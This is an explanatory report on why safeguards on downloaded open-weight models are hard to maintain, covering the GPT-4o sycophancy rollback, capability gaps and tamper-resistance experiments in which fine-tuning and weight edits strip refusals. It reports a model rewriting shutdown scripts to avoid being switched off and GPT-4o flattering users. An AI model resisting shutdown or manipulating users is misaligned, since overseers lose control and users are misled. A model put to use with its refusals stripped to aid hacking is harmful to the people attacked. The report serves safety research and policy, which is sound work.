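# Keeping safeguards current on open-weight AI models, and the lack of shared standards for managing them

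## Open-weight models and how safeguards are normally kept up to date

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Training sets these numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, and anyone who has them can run the model without further help from its developer. A hosted model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, stays on its operator's computers. Users reach it through a website, an app or an API (an interface through which one program calls another), and the operator can log their requests, filter them, change the model or switch it off.

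A model can be both open-weight and hosted. The Chinese company Moonshot AI offered its model Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API from 23 October 2026, and promised on its Kimi blog to publish the weights by 4 November. They were on the download site Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot controlled every copy in use until the weights were published, and since then has controlled only the copies it runs itself.

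### Weights, derivatives and hubs

Running a large model takes expensive hardware. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated what Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, needs to run. At its original precision of 16 bits per weight, it takes up at least 810 gigabytes of memory and requires eleven top-end graphics processors, at an upfront cost above $300,000. Storing each weight in 8 bits halves the memory and reduces the number of processors to eight. Small models can run on a personal computer, as a version of DeepSeek's R1 with 8 billion weights does.

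Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it write in a house style or handle medical vocabulary. It takes little computing power, partly because of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA correction of rank 8 is the product of two narrow grids with 65,536 numbers in total, or 0.4% as many. According to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, from the newsletter aicentral, the job takes hours on a single high-end processor.

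A derivative is a model that someone makes by changing another. They can do this by fine-tuning the model, compressing it to fewer bits, or merging it with others, which combines the weights of several models into one.

Developers and modifiers usually publish through a model hub, a site that stores and distributes models. Hugging Face, the best known, holds more than three million public models, and over 170,000 derivatives descend from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the hub's autumn report. Constellation Research, quoting the hub's summer report, says 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day through the first seven months of 2026. Only 1.5% of the hub's model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of the same summer report. Correcting the most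 popular models would therefore cover most downloads, though download counts do not show how many copies are still running or what people do with them.

Many people call all open-weight models "open source", which Hall (2026), in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, describes as an "imprecise but evocative shorthand". A fully open-source release, such as OLMo from the research institute AI2, also includes the training data and training code, but such releases are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. This matters for repair because someone who has the weights but not the data can change a model freely but cannot look up what in its training caused a fault.

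### Safeguards around the model and safeguards inside it

Developers can put safeguards in the model itself or in the service around it. Service-layer safeguards include filters on inputs and outputs, usage monitoring and account bans. Anthropic, for instance, screens queries to its hosted models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close the accounts behind them, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. These safeguards do not come with downloaded weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside its model, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends such tools against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, but anyone who runs the model can leave the filter out.

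Built-in safeguards are part of a model's weights. The familiar kind is training a model to refuse harmful requests. Another is keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, which Moonshot tried with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data before the open release. In Moonshot's own test, which requires a model to exploit real software flaws, the released version completed 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. By Moonshot's numbers, the safeguard left most of the large gain in hacking ability over Kimi K3 in place.

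Anyone who downloads an open-weight model also gets its built-in safeguards. But they can alter the weights that contain those safeguards, by fine-tuning or other tampering, and how much alteration the safeguards survive has to be tested.

A hosted model normally has both trained refusals and filters. If a trained refusal fails on some requests, the operator can add a filter for those requests the same day and retrain the model later.

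### The maintenance cycle

Safeguards need ongoing maintenance because users find new ways around them and changes made for other purposes can weaken them. Keeping a safeguard current takes five steps: detecting a failure, diagnosing it, making a fix, distributing the fix, and confirming that it works in use.

For a hosted model, one organisation can carry out all five:

1. **Detect.** Requests and answers pass through the operator's computers, so it can look for trouble there, and users know where to complain.
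2. **Diagnose.** The operator can replay the requests that went wrong and compare them with its own records of how it trained the model.
3. **Fix.** It can add a filter, change the model's standing instructions, train the model further or go back to an older version.
4. **Distribute.** It changes what runs on its own machines. Users install nothing and cannot hold on to the faulty version.
5. **Confirm.** It watches the same traffic to see whether the failure has stopped.

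OpenAI went through these steps in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) sets out what happened and when.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Its tests before release had looked good, and so had a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead. It then watched early usage and internal signals, user feedback among them, for two days. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model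 Risk Management*, credit external evaluation with the discovery, where OpenAI credits its own monitoring and its users.)

OpenAI made its first fix late that night by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to do anything to receive the fix. The rollback finished about five days after the rollout began.

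OpenAI mostly diagnosed the problem after fixing it. Its early assessment, which only someone with the training records could have made, was that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that steers training towards some answers and away from others. Users tend to like agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

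Confirming that the fix worked is the least documented step. OpenAI reported that all GPT-4o traffic was back on the earlier version and that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, but it did not publish a measurement of how far sycophancy had fallen.

The episode makes hosted models look slightly easier to fix than they usually are. OpenAI could return to a sound earlier version, but a flaw common to every version would have needed a real repair. The fault was also in the model's manner, where millions of ordinary users could notice it, while a vulnerability known to only a few attackers may stay open much longer. Even so, OpenAI could change every copy of the hosted model. It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published and which had over 3 million monthly downloads when Casper and colleagues wrote.

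### The parties to an open release

Once the weights are public, the work that OpenAI did alone in April 2025 falls to several parties, who differ in what they can observe about the model and how they can control it.

| Party | Role | Steps it could perform |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and publishes the weights | Detect failures in its own tests and on its own service; diagnose; make a fix; publish the fix, but not install it on others' machines; confirm on its own service |
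| Model hub | Stores the files and offers them for download | Detect, through reports and scans of files; distribute, by offering the corrected version, posting warnings or ending downloads of the old one |
| Modifier | Makes and publishes derivatives | Detect; diagnose in part; fix and republish its own derivative; confirm by testing it |
| Hosting company | Runs the model on its own machines for paying customers | All five for its own customers, though diagnosis is limited without the training records |
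| Application builder | Puts the model inside a product | Detect failures in the product; fix them with filters or a change of model; distribute to the product's users; confirm there |
| End user | Uses the product, or runs the model privately | Detect and report; on a private copy, install the fix and check the result |

The same party can fill more than one role. Moonshot develops and hosts Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model at home is both its modifier and its end user.

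Of these parties, the hosting company is in the position most like the one OpenAI was in. Solaiman and colleagues point out that whoever runs an API can monitor it, limit how fast people use it, and block a user at any time. Much open-weight use passes through such companies. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers many models through one interface, seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese-built and open-weight, according to a Mozilla finding cited by Hall. That figure covers only one marketplace and leaves out copies people run on their own machines, which Solaiman and colleagues describe as hard or impossible to monitor.

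Modifiers are the biggest complication in keeping safeguards current. When a developer corrects a model, existing derivatives don't change until each modifier repeats its work on the corrected version. The chain from original to derivative is often long and crosses borders. Most of the American open models above 100 billion weights in the first seven months of 2026 were Chinese models that someone had fine-tuned, compressed, converted to another format or adapted to particular chips, according to an account of Hugging Face's summer report (华尔街见闻). An American chip company could therefore have to redo its work to remove a fault that its version inherited from a Chinese original. Casper and colleagues note that such chains also make it harder to settle who is accountable for a harm.

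Some users chose downloaded weights because nobody can change them from outside. When Anthropic retired two of its Claude models in June 2026, aicentral observed, every application built on them had to migrate or break, while organisations that ran open-weight models on their own hardware did not depend on a provider in this way. This independence also means that owners can keep running a faulty version for as long as they like.

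### Who publishes the leading models

As of late 2026, Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about three trillion weights, is the largest in the world, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) expected it to rank first among open models, based on scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its main Chinese rivals are Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Z.ai's GLM. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reported that two DeepSeek models ranked first and second on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November. In the United States, Nvidia, Thinking Machines Lab and Arcee AI have trained large open models, and OpenAI and Google publish the gpt-oss and Gemma families.

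The research group Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models of 2026 have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, on an index that combines many capability tests. A capability that developers of closed models have only just learned to safeguard may therefore appear in a downloadable model within a year.

Can the maintenance cycle work at all for a model that people have already downloaded, when no single party can reach every copy? Developers, hubs, modifiers, hosting companies and application builders would have to run it. Do they share any rules about who must do what?

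## The argument that updates cannot reach downloaded models, and the replies

Casper and colleagues argue that the risks of open-weight models are hard to manage, starting with the developer's loss of control over downloaded copies. The difficulties they describe disrupt every step of maintaining safeguards. Together, these difficulties support the argument that safeguards on downloaded models become outdated because nobody is in a position to update them.

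### Where the maintenance cycle breaks

Detection is the first thing to become harder when people run copies of a model on their own machines, because there is no central log. Each user holds only a small part of the record, if they keep one at all. Organisations that run Z.ai's GLM-5.2 themselves must do their own logging, monitoring and access control, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Hobbyists may not bother to do this, and criminals have good reason not to disclose what they do.

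Even when someone reports a failure, its cause is hard to diagnose. After several rounds of modification, a harmful answer may come from the original training, a later fine-tune or a merge. Someone may also have planted it deliberately. Casper and colleagues warn of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The original developer has no log of the conversation and may never have examined the modified model that produced the answer.

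Developers can't enforce their quickest fixes on downloaded models. OpenAI could curb GPT-4o's flattery overnight with a new system prompt, but anyone running a downloaded model can delete any prompt or filter its developer supplies. A lasting fix has to change the weights, which users can also modify. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most make them harder to remove.

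Repaired weights also have to replace the copies already in use. The developer can upload new files and take down the old ones, which makes the old version harder to find, but it cannot overwrite a file on somebody else's disk. Each derivative model needs its own repair, and some of the people who made them will have stopped maintaining them.

The developer also cannot confirm that the fix worked in practice, because it can test the new weights in its own lab but cannot see how many people have stopped using the old ones. No one is responsible for the whole update cycle, either. When a hosting company serves a modified version of an already modified model inside a third party's app, each party can reasonably think the repair is someone else's job.

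The UK AI Security Institute makes the same argument in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) and describes the loss of control as permanent. The argument needs little experimental support because it follows from how files work. But it doesn't establish how much harm the loss of control causes, which depends on how many users would adopt a fix and on what other parties can do in the developer's place.

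### Accidents and misuse

Some harm is accidental. If a clinic's chatbot recommends the wrong dose because it was built on a faulty model, the clinic would gladly install a correction. Other harm comes from people who want the model to do what a correction would prevent.

For accidents, the expected number after a fix is

N × p × (1 − a × e)

where N is the number of copies in honest use, p is the chance that a copy causes harm over some period, a is the share of copies whose owners adopt the fix, and e is its effectiveness, the share of harms it prevents on the copies that have it.

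To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, if 100,000 copies each have a 0.001 chance of causing harm, the expected number of accidents is 100. If 60% of owners adopt a fix that prevents 90% of harms, a × e is 0.54 and 46 expected accidents remain. Of these, 40 come from copies that were not updated and 6 from updated copies on which the fix failed.

For a hosted model a is 1, so the same fix would leave 10 accidents. Most of the shortfall comes from incomplete adoption. A perfect fix with 60% adoption still leaves 40 accidents, while the original fix with 80% adoption leaves 28. In this example a developer would do better to work on notices, easy installation and quick conversion to the formats people use than on perfecting the fix.

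The formula also holds only if owners who ignore a fix run the same risks as owners who install it. That is doubtful, since an owner who ignores fixes probably neglects filters too. Suppose the 40,000 copies without the fix each have a 0.0016 chance of harm and the other 60,000 each have a 0.0006 chance. The total before the fix is still 100 expected harms, but about 68 now remain after it.

Now suppose the example also includes 20 people who want the model's help with a crime, each with a 5% chance of success, so the expected number of successes is one. When the fix appears, they keep the old version. For this group *a* is therefore zero, and the expected number stays at one however many honest users update.

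A few misusers will get the fix unintentionally, some because they have little skill and use whatever the hub or a hosting company offers that day, and others because they arrive after the old files are gone. But one public copy elsewhere is enough to supply the rest, and misusers share what they learn. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, described hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2 (talk it out of its refusals). A misuser who can find only the corrected version may still be able to train the correction away, depending on how well it resists tampering.

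### How software patches differ

Software companies have faced a similar problem for decades. They cannot make every user install a patch, and the patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports on its Firefox browser private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who are slow to update.

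AI has made that interval more dangerous. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox security patches to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which used them to build 8 working exploits (programs that use a flaw to run an attacker's code). The model also built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. These attacks gave a restricted user full control of the machine. A downloadable model can do similar work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. It worked from fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but had not yet shipped to users.

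Software patching still works tolerably well, because the person who installs a patch is usually the person it protects. Someone with an outdated browser, for example, risks their own passwords. There are exceptions, such as a hijacked router that attacks other people without its owner noticing. When a model is misused, the harm normally falls on other people, who have no say in whether the fix is installed. That decision belongs to the misuser, whose plans the fix would spoil. An automatic updater would not change this, since the misuser can disconnect the machine.

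Honest users also have more reason to hesitate over a new model than over a browser patch. A patch usually changes a few lines of code, whereas retraining can change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the fault, so a company that has tested its product on the old weights must test it again.

A developer that describes a failure to persuade people to update also tells holders of the old version how to cause it. This is true of both Firefox and open-weight models, but the problem lasts longer for models. Fewer Firefox users are exposed as more of them update, whereas anyone who keeps the old version of a model can still use it against third parties.

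### Filtering by hosting companies

Defenders of open release can answer that few people run the largest models themselves. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up around three terabytes even at 8 bits per weight, over seven times as much as Llama 3.1 405B at the same precision. Many of its users will therefore reach it through a hosting company, which can filter requests and replace a faulty version for all its customers at once. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reported that one such company, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

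This is a good reply when the concern is accidents. In the earlier example of 100,000 copies, hosting companies might run 70,000 and install the fix on every one, while the owners of the other 30,000 adopt it at the old rate of 60%. Overall adoption would then rise to 88%, and expected accidents would fall from 46 to about 21. A developer that alerted a handful of large hosts could achieve much of what OpenAI did alone.

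This reply is weaker against misuse, partly because hosts that can filter requests may not do so. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint evaluation by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. In their tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack networks. If a developer does not block such requests, there is little reason to expect every competing host to block them.

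Someone who wants to misuse a model can look for the most permissive host, or rent bare servers whose owner does not normally read the prompts and install the model there. The cost is low. AISI estimated that, at developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack on a company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed Claude models it tested.

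Hardware also becomes less of a barrier over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card take a year or less to match the performance of the most capable models of any kind. If that pattern holds, abilities that now require a hosting company will soon be available on a gaming computer, where no host can filter anything.

### Obsolescence and the gap between open and closed models

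Another reply is that old models fall out of use without a recall, because people move to newer models that are better and often cheaper. N in the formula therefore shrinks on its own, and a fix that reaches only new downloads eventually reaches most honest users. Misusers may switch for the same reasons. On this view, a faulty version matters only during the months when it is among the most capable models, and even then defenders can use closed models that are more capable.

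AISI's July study is among the most careful measurements of how far closed models are ahead in hacking ability. Its researchers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems for specialists with more than ten years' experience. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack from beginning to end, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI concluded that open models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It gave less weight to the cyber range result because it had only a few ranges, and it thought its set-up slightly underestimated the open models.

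Several others have produced their own figures. Epoch AI compares models on a general index, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by its researcher Barry, uses a separate index of hacking ability. CAISI has tested individual Chinese models. Mozilla fitted a trend to the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human would need. A Lyptus Research study, covered in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, did a similar analysis with 291 hacking tasks.

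The most recent figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026). For each open model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

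| Measured by | What was compared | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Index of hacking ability (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | General ability (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months in general, 4 on hacking |
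| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 2 months at release, 3 months by 3 December |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from the choice of test. In 2026, open models trailed closed ones by roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or not. All the figures count from public releases, but closed laboratories may have reached the same level earlier with unreleased models.

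Whichever figure is right, a short gap supports the obsolescence reply because a better open model soon replaces a faulty one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, followed Kimi K3 by less than four months. But a short gap also weakens the reply because it gives defenders less time to prepare. AISI treats the gap as a period when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. When AISI published in July, it did not know whether open models would repeat the leap in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview had made in April.

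In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that by September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards in place. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Barry's index also ranks GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model for hacking.

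A model can also still do harm after others overtake it. An attacker needs only a model good enough for the target, and the target's defences do not improve each time a laboratory releases a new model. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models. It reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated network attack on average, while they reached step 28.5. On 41 browser flaws, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the leading models did so on 20. Yet in one of ten attempts it completed the whole network attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

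If each attempt independently has a one-in-ten chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. This figure is rough because the one-in-ten rate comes from a single success, and the simulated network had no defenders or alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Such systems will still exist when Kimi K3 is several generations old, and a workable recipe for a dangerous pathogen would remain usable for even longer.

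Old models can also become more capable when they are given more computing power to run. In the Lyptus study, raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million let it handle hacking tasks that take a human 10.5 hours, up from 3.1 hours. That model is closed, but the same should apply to downloaded ones. As computing gets cheaper, the owner of an old model can afford to run it for longer. Obsolescence therefore reduces accidents, because honest users move to newer models, but it does much less to reduce misuse.

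### Many people looking for flaws

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, makes the most prominent case for openness as a safety measure. Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Hugging Face and many other companies signed it. The release of Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as leading American models, prompted the campaign behind the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign.

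The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open weights, many researchers and developers can examine a model, find its vulnerabilities and build safeguards for it. They say open-source software has shown that transparency can be more secure than secrecy. Attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability.

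They also concede the main premise of the structural argument, that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and modified versions are "difficult to trace ...". They consider this a real risk but do not think it justifies a ban.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later in a post on the company's website. He denied ever having advocated a ban, called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control. But he disagreed with them about safety. He did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely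 available materials, while making and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted safety tests before release, for both open and closed models, to settle such questions.

Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or products built on open ones. Their arguments therefore have to be judged on their merits. Neither document measures whether attackers or defenders gain more.

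The evidence from elsewhere is thin and mixed. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, and its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the organisation SaferAI, answers that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Anthropic's experience shows that defenders can benefit from a closed model. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations to which it gave early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But Anthropic chose those organisations, and other defenders had to wait.

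The reply about repair is strong for the early steps of the cycle. Outsiders with the weights can look inside a model, rerun a failure as often as they like and test a correction. With a hosted model, they can only report what they noticed, as ChatGPT's users did with GPT-4o's flattery. Some outsiders will be misusers who keep what they find or pass it to each other, but that is also true of hosted models.

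The comparison with open-source software fails when it comes to distributing fixes. When an outsider proposes a bug fix for an open-source program, the maintainers can read it line by line and add it to the version everyone updates from. An outsider's fix to a model usually arrives as another derivative model, with millions or billions of changed numbers that nobody can review line by line. If a hundred people each fix a different flaw, the result is a hundred partly repaired models, and merging them may weaken some of the repairs. Someone has to train the fixes into a single version and persuade people to switch to it.

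The letter's signatories included the companies best placed to do the persuading. Fireworks, Together AI and Baseten host open models for customers, and Hugging Face runs the largest hub. In the letter, the signatories ask policymakers for computing power, shared datasets, evaluation tools and restraint in regulating open models. The letter does not commit them to tracing faulty versions, warning their users or ceasing to serve those versions.

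### Fixed weights as a basis for research

The last reply is that the permanence criticized in the structural argument is also useful. AISI counts it among the benefits of open models, since downloaded weights are a dependable base that no provider can alter or retire. Some of AISI's own safety research requires access to weights. Casper and colleagues, who make the case about lost control, also credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

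Research on hosted models is hard to repeat. The flattering version of GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for less than a week. After that, researchers had no copy on which to repeat OpenAI's diagnosis or check whether a new test for sycophancy would have caught the fault. Anyone who studies gpt-oss-120b, which can be downloaded, can name the exact file, and a critic can run the same experiment on it years later. This works only if both use the same precision and settings, because a hosting company may serve a compressed copy that behaves a little differently.

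The reply is sound, but it does not make old versions safer. A misuser can keep the same copy that a critic needs to check an experiment. A developer could separate the two uses to some extent by withdrawing a faulty version from public download and giving researchers access on request, but their work would then depend on the developer's permission again. For most models, the risk is small and open archives are the better choice. The choice is harder for a model with dangerous abilities, and it depends partly on how much work a misuser would need to do to remove the safeguards. Researchers can measure this because they can also download the weights and attack them.

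## Experiments on how long built-in safeguards last

Attackers keep changing their methods, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues observed in *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Developers cannot update copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so the safeguards in those copies have to withstand attacks devised after training.

Built-in safeguards often have to last without help from filters. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, found that the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. However, the model often showed signs of recognising that it was in a test.

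A built-in safeguard is therefore only as good as its tamper resistance, meaning the amount of modification it survives.

### How the experiments work

Researchers train a safeguard into a model and measure the model's harmful and general abilities. They then modify the model within a stated budget and measure both again. They usually also run the same attack on an unprotected model to see how much difference the safeguard made.

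The budget is often measured in training steps. In each step, the training program runs a batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights once. A thousand steps with batches of 64 examples therefore process 64,000 examples, some of which may be repeats.

The measure of harm depends on the safeguard. If the developer trained the model to refuse, researchers send it harmful requests and count how many it answers, usually with another model as the grader. If the developer tried to remove knowledge, researchers test the model for it, often with WMDP, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. The questions are harmless but cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need. A model without that knowledge should score about 25% by guessing.

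General ability matters because a safeguard could pass any test of harm by ruining the model, and an attack can ruin the model too. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) looked for the most harmful result regardless of side effects, and found that some of the modified models complied with harmful requests but may have lost the competence to give useful help. They therefore counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a test of general knowledge by no more than 10%. Another test framework, *TamperTest*, tracks safety and ability throughout the modification, which also shows how quickly a safeguard fails.

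### Defenders' claims and outside tests

According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose a defence often report that it resists harmful fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attack these defences, the best last several hundred steps, and many fail within dozens of steps. The UK AI Security Institute says dozens of examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current methods.

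The size of the gap is hard to judge from these figures because some are in examples and others are in steps. Several hundred steps in batches of 64 can process tens of thousands of examples. Better evidence comes from teams that repeated developers' own tests of their published defences.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) evaluated the durability of two defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which first appeared in December 2024. The first defence, RepNoise, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful questions. Its developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of such questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The second, TAR (tampering attack resistance), simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that those attacks fail. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced it in *Tamper-Resistant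 Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), where they tested it against 28 attacks and reported resistance for up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps.

To test RepNoise, Qi and colleagues used the original code, data and settings, but shuffled the training examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three settings, the most successful run left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

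TAR lowered a model's score on WMDP's biology questions to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. In its developers' tests, two of three attacks left the score there and one raised it to about 45%. Qi and colleagues then ran each of the three attacks five times, for 1,000 steps each time. The best run of each attack raised the score above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

The developers' results fell within the range that the repeated runs produced, so they had not misreported anything. But attack results vary a great deal from run to run, and an attacker can keep trying until an attempt works.

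Small changes to the set-up also made a large difference. A widely used training program broke both defences more reliably than the developers' own programs did. An early version of TAR saw its score on the biology questions rise from 25% to over 45% without any tampering, because the researchers put the questions in the model's usual chat format. A later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions and did noticeably worse on ordinary tasks that the original tests had not covered.

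Tamirisa and colleagues reported the average result over their 28 attacks, which can hide a single successful attack. If a defence held 27 attacks to a score of 25% but let one reach 60%, the average would be 26%, barely above guessing. Yet any attacker who found the successful method would recover most of the knowledge.

The study's most revealing test used harmless training material. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, the RepNoise model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. TAR's score on the dangerous biology questions mostly recovered after training on text that its developers had never meant it to forget. The models could not have learned the dangerous knowledge from this material, so it must still have been in their weights, and the defences had made it harder to access.

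### Independent tests in 2026

Later tests have used many more attacks. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models, all with 8 billion weights or fewer, against nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and attack, they ran 40 trials to search for the most damaging settings, as a determined attacker might. Five of the models were versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including TAR, with weights from the defences' developers.

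The researchers scored the models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they complied with harmful requests. After the most damaging attack, all 21 models scored above 0.74 while keeping at least 90% of their general knowledge score. The stage of training at which developers released a model seemed to affect its resistance, but in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3, so the release stage offers no simple rule for choosing a resistant model.

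Most defence research concentrates on fine-tuning, but an attacker may not need to train anything. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried two well-known methods that need few resources. One edits the weights directly and the other manipulates the model's input. They tested TAR and a newer defence, SEAM, which is meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities.

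Editing the model directly was far more effective than manipulating its input. The table gives the share of harmful requests that an 8-billion-weight Llama model answered before and after the edit, for each of three standard sets.

| Safeguard | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
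| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

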